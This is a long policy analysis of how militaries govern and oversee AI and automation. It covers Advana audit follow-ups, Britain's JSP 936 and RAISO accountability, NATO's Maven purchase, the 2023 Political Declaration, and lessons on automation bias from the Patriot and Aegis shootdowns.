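Advana had a new structure by the time the audit came out. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered it split into three programs. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) made the central data layer the War Data Platform and gave the financial tools their own team. A third team handles the remaining applications, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Split Advana Data Platform*. CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, but its programs continue unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

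The most encouraging change came in September 2026, when the Department of War announced that an independent examination had found Advana's controls over financial reporting well designed and effective from November 2025 to June 2026. Advana had received an adverse opinion the year before, a former senior defense official said in DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026). CDAO had told the auditors that this annual examination covers its reviews of privileged users, so the result is decent indirect evidence that those reviews have improved. The examination concerns the financial side, which the inspector general's team left out, so it provides no evidence about checks on ammunition or readiness data.

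The platform has also grown. The Department of War (2026) counted more than 700 data sources in July. By October there were 800, and CDAO's data work reached about 3 million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). A "source" may not be equivalent to one of the audit's 437 systems. The user count is close to the size of the whole workforce, so it probably includes many people who rarely or never log in. Still, reviewing 3 million accounts at two minutes each would take 100,000 hours, so CDAO would have to use personnel records to automate most account closures and reserve manual reviews for sensitive data.

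Wartime demand makes it harder to insist on agreements. In June, Stanley, the head of CDAO, said the platform had added dozens of new data feeds in real time during the war in Iran, according to DefenseScoop. In written testimony in May, Stanley (2026) credited the teams working on Maven with meeting Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. To spare commanders a wait of weeks for signatures, CDAO could connect an urgent feed at once and set a deadline of, say, 30 days for the agreement. That would still be far quicker than the three years the airlift system took.

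In June the government gave Accenture Federal Services a contract worth up to $821 million over five years to integrate the platform. The work includes the service desk, through which users request access to particular data, so the contractor will probably have some influence over how carefully those requests are reviewed. A former official told DefenseScoop that many of the people responsible for the earlier problems would do the work. The Pentagon defended the award as competitive and tied to measurable results.

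The department's financial priorities may also delay fixes to access controls. The comptroller, Jules Hurst, wants a clean financial audit by 2028 and is using the platform to bring together data from older systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* that Hurst said the department could not modernize all those systems in two years and would focus on validating the data first. Officials will no longer treat weaknesses in controls as a main measure of progress. That may be the quickest way to a clean audit, but it gives managers less reason to fix controls such as account reviews.

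### The inspector general's other AI evaluations

The Department of War's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has also evaluated Maven, in a classified report issued on February 10, 2026, a month before Feinberg ordered CDAO to take over the program. The OIG's public page for the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* gives the title, the report number and a count of one open recommendation, whose text is classified. The page does not mark the recommendation as significant, but it could still concern a serious problem. It is unclear from the title whether the evaluators looked at accounts, training or logs.

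The Department of Defense OIG's evaluation of CDAO's governance, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024), is much more open. It found that the office still had no approved charter in June 2024, two years after the deadline. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that had merged to form CDAO, and the draft policies dealt with only six of those documents. CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about which of them was responsible for parts of it. The OIG had also planned to examine how CDAO buys and develops AI products, but dropped this to concentrate on policy.

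One of the two recommendations from 2024 called for the charter and a department-wide instruction on data and AI. Officials were still waiting to close it in December 2024, Federal News Network reported, and it apparently remained open when the inspector general's office began its follow-up in June 2026. The notice, the Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), lists five earlier reports, including the 2024 evaluation and the classified Maven report but not the Advana audit. The auditors promised to track the Advana audit's recommendations separately, so a good result in the follow-up would not mean that CDAO had fixed its account reviews.

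Two other evaluations could produce useful findings. In September 2025 the Department of Defense OIG (2025) began evaluating how the military uses AI to screen recruits' medical histories. In April 2026 the Department of War OIG (2026) announced an evaluation of training for the people who work on the Joint Fires Network, which helps commands share information about targets. The announcement does not mention AI, but the training questions are probably similar to those for Maven.

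The Pentagon's operational testing office, another source of independent evidence, has removed its public reports from its website, including annual reports that the law requires it to publish online. Readers now need a military identity card to see them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the department had earlier cut the office's staff by about 74 percent. An official defended the removal by saying that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a profile of US weaknesses. That concern is reasonable for a weapon's technical faults but less persuasive for basic administrative facts, such as the number of faulty access forms in the Advana audit.

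## British and allied rules on who answers for military AI

Each large organization in Britain's Ministry of Defence must appoint a senior officer to answer for how it uses AI. This rule comes from the ministry's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, better known as JSP 936. Joint Service Publications (JSPs) set rules for the whole ministry and all three armed services.

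Unlike the US directive on autonomous weapons, JSP 936 plainly covers decision support. Its examples include software that recognizes objects in surveillance video, tools that suggest courses of action, and logistics planning tools. It excludes everyday office software such as Microsoft's Copilot, provided that what the software produces carries little risk. Provisions that use "must" are compulsory, while those that use "should", including several of the most useful, are only recommendations.

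The current version of the directive appears to be 1.1, from November 2024. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026, but no newer version seems to be public. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

### The Responsible AI Senior Officer

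The officer, called the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), must give subordinates clear responsibilities for AI. Each year the organization must send the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, a statement about the ethics of its AI, with evidence that others can audit.

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 organizations had nominated a RAISO by October 2025. They include the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force (RAF) and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. The report lists the organizations but does not name the officers.

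According to the report, RAISOs do not test or certify systems, or direct the use of AI in operations. These limits are sensible, since one general cannot inspect every model the Army uses. But they make a RAISO responsible for whether the organization has a way to catch a bad model, not for the model itself, which is someone else's responsibility. The report also says that RAISOs "do not own all organisational levers". This is a concern if, as Gaube and colleagues argue, an overseer without the power to prevent harm provides only an illusion of control.

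An earlier title was AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). Managers often distinguish responsibility, which a person can share or delegate, from accountability, which stays with one person. The new title may therefore be slightly weaker, although the ministry may have changed it only because the old one was clumsy.

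### Who approves at each level of risk

A team must assess the ethical risk of its project at the start, and again whenever a change in scope or outputs could alter that risk. The team rates the risk by considering impact and likelihood together, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
| --- | --- |
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
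| Major | A defense-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organization itself, which may delegate the decision |

AI that helps apply force gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. The team must also refer the project to the ministry's AI policy unit if the risk is high enough.

Teams rate residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended, so their ratings can be too low. Automation bias weakens review by analysts, the safeguard that teams are most likely to count on. Suppose a model wrongly labels 5 trucks in 100 as missile launchers, and the team expects analysts to catch nine out of ten of these errors. The team would then expect 0.5 wrong labels per 100 trucks to get through. If hurried analysts catch only half, 2.5 get through, five times as many. By then, a less senior body may have approved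 the project based on the lower estimate.

Outsiders can't see how teams choose between the "major" and "severe" ratings. The toolkit for assessing ethical risk is in the second part of JSP 936, which was not public in 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards for defense projects. The law firm Burges Salmon reported that the ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners that follows the same policy.

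### Training, records and human checks

JSP 936 describes the purpose of training better than the published US course outlines do. It says users need to learn how a system behaves and where it fails, so they can judge how far to trust it in different conditions. Training should include unusual cases that stress both the user and the system and make users fall back on other methods. For a launcher detector, that could mean showing users footage of trucks carrying pipes at dusk, which can look like launchers, and then having them work for an hour without the tool.

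The directive calls this kind of training essential but does not require it. It requires only that staff receive "appropriate" training and supervision until they are competent. When the ministry published the directive, it had no established competency profiles for AI roles, so a command could probably comply by giving staff a short online course.

The record-keeping rules mostly cover model development. Developers must record where their data came from and control changes to it. Every model for real use must come with the information people need to judge its risks, which should include known errors. An instructor could turn those errors into the short card of common mistakes that Maven's published courses lack. Anyone who uses AI to produce a document must say so in it.

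JSP 936 does not require a log of what each user saw and did, although other ministry policies on information systems might. An investigator could therefore learn which data trained the detector but not whether the analyst opened the video.

A team must set out where people control the AI and who is accountable in each context of use, and must revisit both when the context changes. It must also analyze which tasks go to people and which to the AI, so that someone remains accountable for the effects. The directive recommends, but does not require, that a subject expert check the AI's output when it supports an important or risky decision. Whoever supplied bad training data must answer for it, so responsibility does not fall entirely on the user. This is fairer than the GenAI.mil rule, which makes users accountable for whatever they produce with the tool.

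### One tool in three commands

Suppose scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, propose a tool that finds missile launchers in drone video for the Army. They must start by identifying their RAISO, seeking legal advice and assessing the ethical risk, including the risk to civilians near a target. A wrong label could contribute to a death, so the impact is high. Because the team expects every analyst to watch the original video, it rates the remaining risk as "major" and sends the proposal to a defense-wide committee. If the team were less confident that analysts would do this, it might rate the risk as "severe", and the second permanent secretary would have to decide.

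The team trains the model, and a separate group verifies it with data not used in training. They must define the conditions in which it works, such as daylight video of open ground from below 3,000 meters. They must also test it at the edges of those conditions and show that it behaves safely outside them.

When the Army takes over the tool, Dstl's RAISO must ensure that the Army has people to answer for it. The Army's RAISO must understand and accept the risk. This requirement is the best feature of the British system and the closest a RAISO comes to having a veto, because an officer who doesn't understand the risk should refuse to accept it.

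The RAF and Cyber and Specialist Operations Command then also ask for the tool. The RAF's drones fly higher, so the original tests no longer apply, and the team has to test again and reconsider who controls what. Three RAISOs now answer for the same software. Each submits an annual statement that covers dozens of systems and may include only one line about this one.

The following spring, an update makes the tool label pipe trucks as launchers. The commands must monitor its performance "at an appropriate rate", which the directive leaves them to define. The Army checks monthly, notices the errors and takes the tool out of use, as the directive requires when a system behaves outside acceptable bounds. The RAF, which checks twice a year, keeps using it. The public part of JSP 936 does not explicitly require the Army to warn the other commands. The ministry's 2025 report described groups that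 organizations were setting up to coordinate oversight of tools they pass to each other, and one of those groups might pass on the warning in time.

### How JSP 936 has worked in practice

The Ministry of Defence concluded in that report that its work on responsible AI was at a "formative stage". All the RAISO statements identified a shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge. Over half of the 17 organizations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, so as many as eight had not, though a minority did not yet use AI. The ministry also judged that governance matched the level of AI activity. It based this judgment on the organizations' own accounts, and did not publish how many AI systems they had, how they rated those systems or whether anyone had ever halted one. In the summary, the ministry promises to act on the report's recommendations, but the published version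 does not list them.

According to the report, some organizations had appointed working-level officers who spread guidance, report AI incidents and can take a problem to the RAISO, a practice that deserves wider use. In the launcher example, such an officer in an RAF squadron could have heard about the pipe trucks from an Army counterpart within a day.

The ministry also has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel of outside experts, which has no decision-making power. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), members wanted better ways for people to disagree with a machine. They also suggested future doctrine could consider how to track the many small actions that different AI systems inform, and how people checked them. Such tracking would begin to fill the gap in JSP 936 on users' decisions. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute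 told the panel that harm occurs only if a person accepts a false output and acts on it, so safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge or disregard it.

The panel met in December 2025 for the first time since February, and the Ministry of Defence had not yet confirmed who would chair it in future. Drone Wars, which campaigns against military AI, reported in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) that the ministry had since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The ministry does not appear to have confirmed the change, and it still described the panel as active on its website in August 2026.

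The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which the government announced in June 2026 and created to move faster, may be the most serious test of JSP 936. It reports directly to the head of the armed forces. According to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, it will start with intelligence analysis and military planning and has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". The government promises responsible deployment but does not specify whether the exemptions cover the directive. The ministry also advertised for a chief AI officer to bring AI into operation across the military, according to City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief*.

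There has been plenty of outside criticism, but little of it rests on evidence about particular systems. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas where JSP 936 is difficult to apply, including evidence and human interaction with AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Their analysis of the directive's requirements helps find gaps but does not establish how often commands encounter them. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that the monitoring rule has not yet led to concrete contract terms. If so, the supplier in the launcher example might have no duty to help the Army find out what the update changed.

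*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) criticized secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on contractors. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) called for mandatory testing and more transparency. JSP 936 already makes testing mandatory inside the ministry, but outsiders cannot currently tell whether it happens, so transparency would probably add more than another testing requirement.

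A freedom of information request showed that the UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). Leaving checks to staff fits the directive's exemption for low-risk office work. But a policy on how to approve strikes is not low-risk, even if it was drafted with an ordinary chatbot.

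Parliament has pressed for speed as well as caution. A parliamentary report warned that Britain was moving too slowly on military AI and needed better skills and data, according to Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield*. A parliamentary committee urged the ministry to become more comfortable taking risks. Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of compliance with JSP 936, so there are no published British figures to compare with the counts of faulty forms at Advana.

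### NATO's version of Maven

NATO bought its own version of Maven, called MSS NATO, on March 25, 2025. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from the alliance's communications and information agency (NCIA), announced the purchase for Allied Command Operations, which commands NATO's military operations. DefenseScoop reported that NATO went from outlining the requirement to buying the system in only six months, and that NATO called the purchase one of its fastest ever. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that NATO did not disclose the price and planned to start using the software within 30 days.

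Public information identifies only some of the headquarters that use it. Janes reported that NATO had installed it at SHAPE, its supreme headquarters in Belgium, and at the joint force command in Brunssum in the Netherlands, and that the command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to follow. Vice Adm. Morley told Janes that users were "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" and urged care with the data going into and out of it.

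In August 2025 SHAPE sponsored Maven training for selected staff at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). The center planned to build the software into the exercises it directs. Exercises are a promising place to teach users how far to trust the software, because the people running them can plant a false label and see who accepts it. NATO does not appear to have published who taught the course, what it covered or whether users elsewhere must pass a test.

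There also seems to be no public account of how MSS NATO separates allies' data and accounts. This is harder than in a national system, because access depends on nationality as well as rank and duty. Suppose Norway shares a drone video with Britain and four other allies but not with the remaining 26. An officer from one of the excluded countries may sit beside a British analyst at Brunssum and do the same job. The software has to hide the video from that officer and stop a language model from summarizing it in a report that both can read. NATO could explain its general rules for this without revealing what any ally shares.

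It is also unclear who would answer for a bad label. Under JSP 936, when Britain uses foreign-built AI, a RAISO must be satisfied that it meets British policy. The directive does not make clear whether it counts as British use when a British analyst accepts a false label on a system that NATO bought from an American company, or which of the 17 RAISOs should have checked the software. NATO has its own principles for responsible AI, and an alliance board was developing a certification standard when the ministry wrote JSP 936. NATO does not appear to have announced that MSS NATO has met such a standard.

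### The Political Declaration of 2023

The broadest international text on these duties is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States launched it in The Hague in February 2023 and released a revised version that November. Under one of its ten measures, states should train the people who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make sound judgments in context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

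Including approvers matters because they often see less of the evidence than users do. Other measures call for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses and for documentation that a state's own defense personnel can audit.

The declaration is not legally binding. It sets out what states "should" do and provides no inspections or penalties, so a state could endorse it without training anyone. Officials can still cite their country's endorsement when they ask for a training budget.

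In late November 2024, the State Department counted 58 states that had endorsed the declaration, including Britain but not China or Russia. It does not appear to have published a later count. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn US support, and its June 2026 order for a curriculum on what AI systems can and cannot do is consistent with the declaration's training measure. But the administration has shown little interest in new commitments of this kind. Reuters reported that in February 2026 the United States declined to join a separate declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain.

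### A responsible officer or an authorizing official

The British system makes it easier to find out who accepted a tool when it moved between organizations. In the launcher example, an investigator could ask the Army's RAISO what Dstl had disclosed about pipe trucks and why the Army thought the risk acceptable. The US arrangement of a program office and an authorizing official has no obvious equivalent, and the published passages of the Feinberg memo on Maven did not create one.

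The US arrangement makes it easier to trace what officials approved, because an authorizing official signs for one system on one network and a program office keeps that system's test plans. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined a hypothetical targeting program and found that its test strategy would be the main document for turning concerns about AI into tests. An official who focuses on a single system can also criticize it bluntly, as in Chiulli's memo on NGC2. A RAISO who relied on summaries from dozens of projects would probably not have noticed that the NGC2 prototype kept no user logs.

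Each arrangement can turn into mere paperwork. A RAISO can submit a well-written annual statement without having seen any of the tools in use, and the auditable evidence behind it may be mostly forms filled in by other people. An authorizing official's approval covers only security. The US test strategy should cover accuracy, but the 2026 analysis found that much of the specific advice on testing AI is in supplementary CDAO guidance rather than in the core testing rules. A program office that followed only the core rules could produce a complete plan that hardly covered how the model fails.

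A reasonable test of either arrangement is how often officials reject or halt a tool. If 17 RAISOs sign statements for five years and none of them rejects a tool, sends one back for more tests or takes one out of use, the signatures probably mean little. The ministry could publish the number of refusals and halts each year without naming any systems, and the Pentagon could do the same for its authorizing officials.

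## Patriot and Aegis: how organizations teach operators to trust automation

Britain's directive and the Political Declaration both call for users who know when to doubt a system. The U.S. Army's Patriot and the U.S. Navy's Aegis, two air-defense systems from the 1980s, provide a long record of armed forces trying to teach this. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors toward them. Their software applies rules that engineers wrote, with criteria such as speed, altitude and course, rather than modern machine learning, so the record is poor evidence about how neural networks fail. It is more useful for studying organizations, because the Army and the Navy gave their crews similar automation but different ideas of how far to trust it.

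Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared the two. Both systems let users choose how much the software does.

| What the software does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting | Who fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shows a track for a person to identify | Manual identification | Manual identification | A person |
| Identifies the track by set criteria | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | A person |
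| Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the user | Semiautomatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | A person |
| Engages tracks that meet set conditions | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | The software, unless a person stops it |

Both systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded signal to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, or a friend with a broken transponder.

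### A Tornado classified as a missile

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the battery's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the Patriot crew. The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

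The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry, which listed eight contributory factors. Several did not involve the Patriot crew's judgment. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighboring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

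Training was another factor. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react fast, fire early and trust the system. They had practiced recognizing generic threats but not false alarms. The inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed. But crews could use a delay well only if they had been taught that a classification might change.

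FlightGlobal called the operators newly trained, while the ministry called them fully trained. Both can be true, because a soldier can complete every required course without ever seeing the system apply a wrong label. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). An audit that checked only for broken rules would therefore have found little to report about the crew.

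### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that they kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's follow-up on its operators.

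In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, meaning to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, as The Register (2004) reported.

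The two shootdowns involved different mistakes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a wrong label. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, which fits the Tornado shootdown. In the F/A-18 case, the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Under the standby procedure, which commanders had added as a safeguard, a routine order had the same effect as an order to fire.

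An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed the recommendation to hindsight. At least on the public evidence, he has the better argument, because the board wanted to punish one person for a trap that commanders had built into the procedure.

### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army was delighted with the result.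 Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that the Army's confidence in automatic mode was dangerous. Over the following years, the Army cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. By 2002, its guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues.

Hawley has a stake in this account, because the shootdowns proved him right, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, reached a similar view in the public summary of its review. The board judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. The board also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training to trust it, were suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties,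 more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged.

Because of that ratio, even a very accurate system can produce alarms that are often wrong. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 sorties, then over 41,000 sorties it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. Hawley counts 11 engagements in the actual war, two of them against friendly aircraft. If every drill had ended with a real missile, a crew would have learned to expect no false alarms.

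Long quiet shifts made this worse. In 2004, Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, then the Army's air-defense chief, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, he worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation".

The Army responded by adding oversight to engagement decisions, putting incidents like those of 2003 into training, and teaching crews how to question the system's labels. The Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot shots. But Hawley reported that, as of 2017, courses were not much longer, soldiers still left these jobs before becoming really proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

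### Aegis settings and the training of a ship's crew

On an Aegis ship, the captain can decide in advance which automatic functions to switch on and what conditions a track must meet, so the crew can discuss a rule before anyone is in danger. Kahn and colleagues report that several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, even when the software could do the work.

The crew also trains and qualifies as a team. The cruiser USS Vincennes is the best-documented example because its training record became evidence in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). In the months before the ship reached the Persian Gulf, the crew completed refresher training, took part in two fleet exercises and practiced against simulated small boats and suicide aircraft. Three exercises tested how they applied the rules of engagement.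 In the Philippines, they had to pick out attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic, then reviewed a reconstruction of what their screens had shown. The Navy gave the ship its top readiness ratings.

Vincennes deployed early and missed two exercises designed for the Gulf and part of the second fleet exercise. The captain had certified all his officers for their posts, although the officer who coordinated air defense had not completed the formal qualification.

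### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. A sailor picked up a military IFF code that the crew associated with those F-14s and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The code appeared briefly and may have come from another aircraft at the airport, because the sailor's equipment kept querying the area around the runway until someone moved its range setting by hand. Another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens.

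An officer jumped up and suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged him with a raised hand. Sailors then began to report that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, when it had in fact been climbing since takeoff. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the possible threat, and two missiles destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 with about 290 people on board.

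The officer advising Rogers on air defense had the correct altitude on a console in front of him, but he passed on the reports of a descent without checking the console. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", he told investigators, meaning colleagues he knew to be reliable. Medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress rejects information that does not fit the story they expect.

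### What Aegis displayed

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, citing a 2018 article by Anthony Tingle in the naval magazine *Proceedings*. The US Department of Defense investigation confirms that the aircraft was climbing, but not that Aegis identified it as civilian. A crew member gave the track its first label, "unknown-assumed enemy". Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking.

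The system recorded a steady climb, a speed normal for an airliner, and an IFF code in the mode that civilian aircraft use. These were good clues that the aircraft was civilian, but none was conclusive, because Iranian military aircraft also used that mode and sometimes followed airline routes. The clues were also hard to see together, because the large screens could not show altitude in real time and an officer had to read it from a smaller display. The large screens did show the tag "F-14", which was a human mistake but now looked like the ship's own data.

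The Vincennes case is therefore only partly the reverse of the Patriot case. The crew disregarded correct data, but this is not a clear case of algorithm aversion, because Aegis had not identified the aircraft as civilian and so they were not overruling it. They relied on what other crew members said instead of reading the numbers, either because they had no time or because they saw no reason to.

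The senior officers disagreed about how much this mattered. Crowe doubted that either the F-14 label or the false descent had determined the decision to fire. Gen. George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The investigating officer, Rear Adm. William Fogarty, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. Crist gave the air-defense adviser a letter of censure, and the defense secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. The investigation found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy.

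Investigators knew the true altitude because Aegis had recorded it. Several sailors remembered about 7,800 feet, but Aegis did not record that figure until after the missiles struck, when the airliner was falling. The tapes also preserved many operators' button presses, so the Navy could check junior sailors' memories against a record. But the console actions of the captain, the air-defense adviser and the tactical action officer, the three people closest to the decision, were not preserved, and for them the Navy had to rely on testimony.

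The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and two of his crew thought it was a pilgrimage flight. The two crew members recalled telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Rogers never received the correct assessment that the aircraft was not a threat.

### How far training explains the difference

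Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army built in a bias toward the system and the Navy a bias toward the human. The evidence about the Army is strong, because the British inquiry, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all describe training that encouraged trust in the system. The evidence about the Navy is weaker. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, which warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is not evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned.

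The same manual tells sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and it does not send the right IFF reply. A crew that followed this rule could also have shot down the Tornado, so being skeptical of equipment does not make people slower to fire.

The missions also differed. In 2003 Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave operators little time to act, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had poor communications with other units. Vincennes faced one aircraft for seven minutes and had radio links to other ships, but it was in a gunfight beneath 18 commercial air routes that covered at least half the navigable water. Kahn and colleagues do not compare accident rates, and there are too few public cases to calculate them. Their study shows convincingly that two organizations can use similar automation very differently, but it does not establish that the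 Navy's way is safer.

*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation that puts more weight on how the military buys and builds software. It cites Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and a 2017 destroyer collision, after which a Navy review criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. Design clearly mattered, because better criteria might have kept the Tornado from being classified as a missile, and a better screen might have shown Rogers that the aircraft was climbing. But "largely fixed" is too strong, since within weeks in 2003 commanders changed the launchers' status and then took away Patriot units' authority to fire, all without new software. The first change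 went badly, which is a reason to test new procedures as carefully as new software.

Training probably made the Tornado shootdown more likely because it discouraged the Patriot crew from waiting, which might have saved the aircraft. But a working transponder would have prevented the shootdown even with the same crew.

### Practices for software with many users

Drills with false alarms would be easy to spread. An instructor could show analysts 100 clips of labeled vehicles, with the same share of wrong labels as the model has produced in that region. This would take an afternoon at most. Units can also learn from accidents they weren't involved in. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, used the Tornado case to draw lessons for Australia's own new air-defense system.

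Each headquarters could also follow the Aegis practice of setting rules in advance by writing down which automatic functions it uses, under what conditions and on whose authority, and revising the list for each theater. Software that many units configure for themselves needs such rules more than a ship does, because newcomers can't assume that the settings match those at their last post. The F/A-18 case suggests that a button's label should also show what the button will do in the current mode, since "Approve" might save a target for discussion in one headquarters and send it to a strike cell in another.

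One lesson from Vincennes is that a label on the screen should show whether a model or a person assigned it, so that operators don't mistake a colleague's guess for sensor data. Another comes from Crowe, who wanted air-defense officers to confirm important reports themselves, especially reports that change the tactical picture just before the captain fires. For the truck, that would mean opening the video before the strike, no matter how many people had already repeated the word "launcher".

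Certifying a whole team is much harder to copy. It works on a ship because the same people stand watch together for months, but even there a reassignment can weaken the team. Rogers moved his best air-defense officer to the seat beside him and a less experienced officer took over the vacant post, which Crist thought in hindsight had removed a double check. In a headquarters where staff rotate every few years and the person who labels a truck may work in another building, a team certificate would soon be out of date. An army could still certify the small group that approves strikes and retest it whenever a key member leaves.

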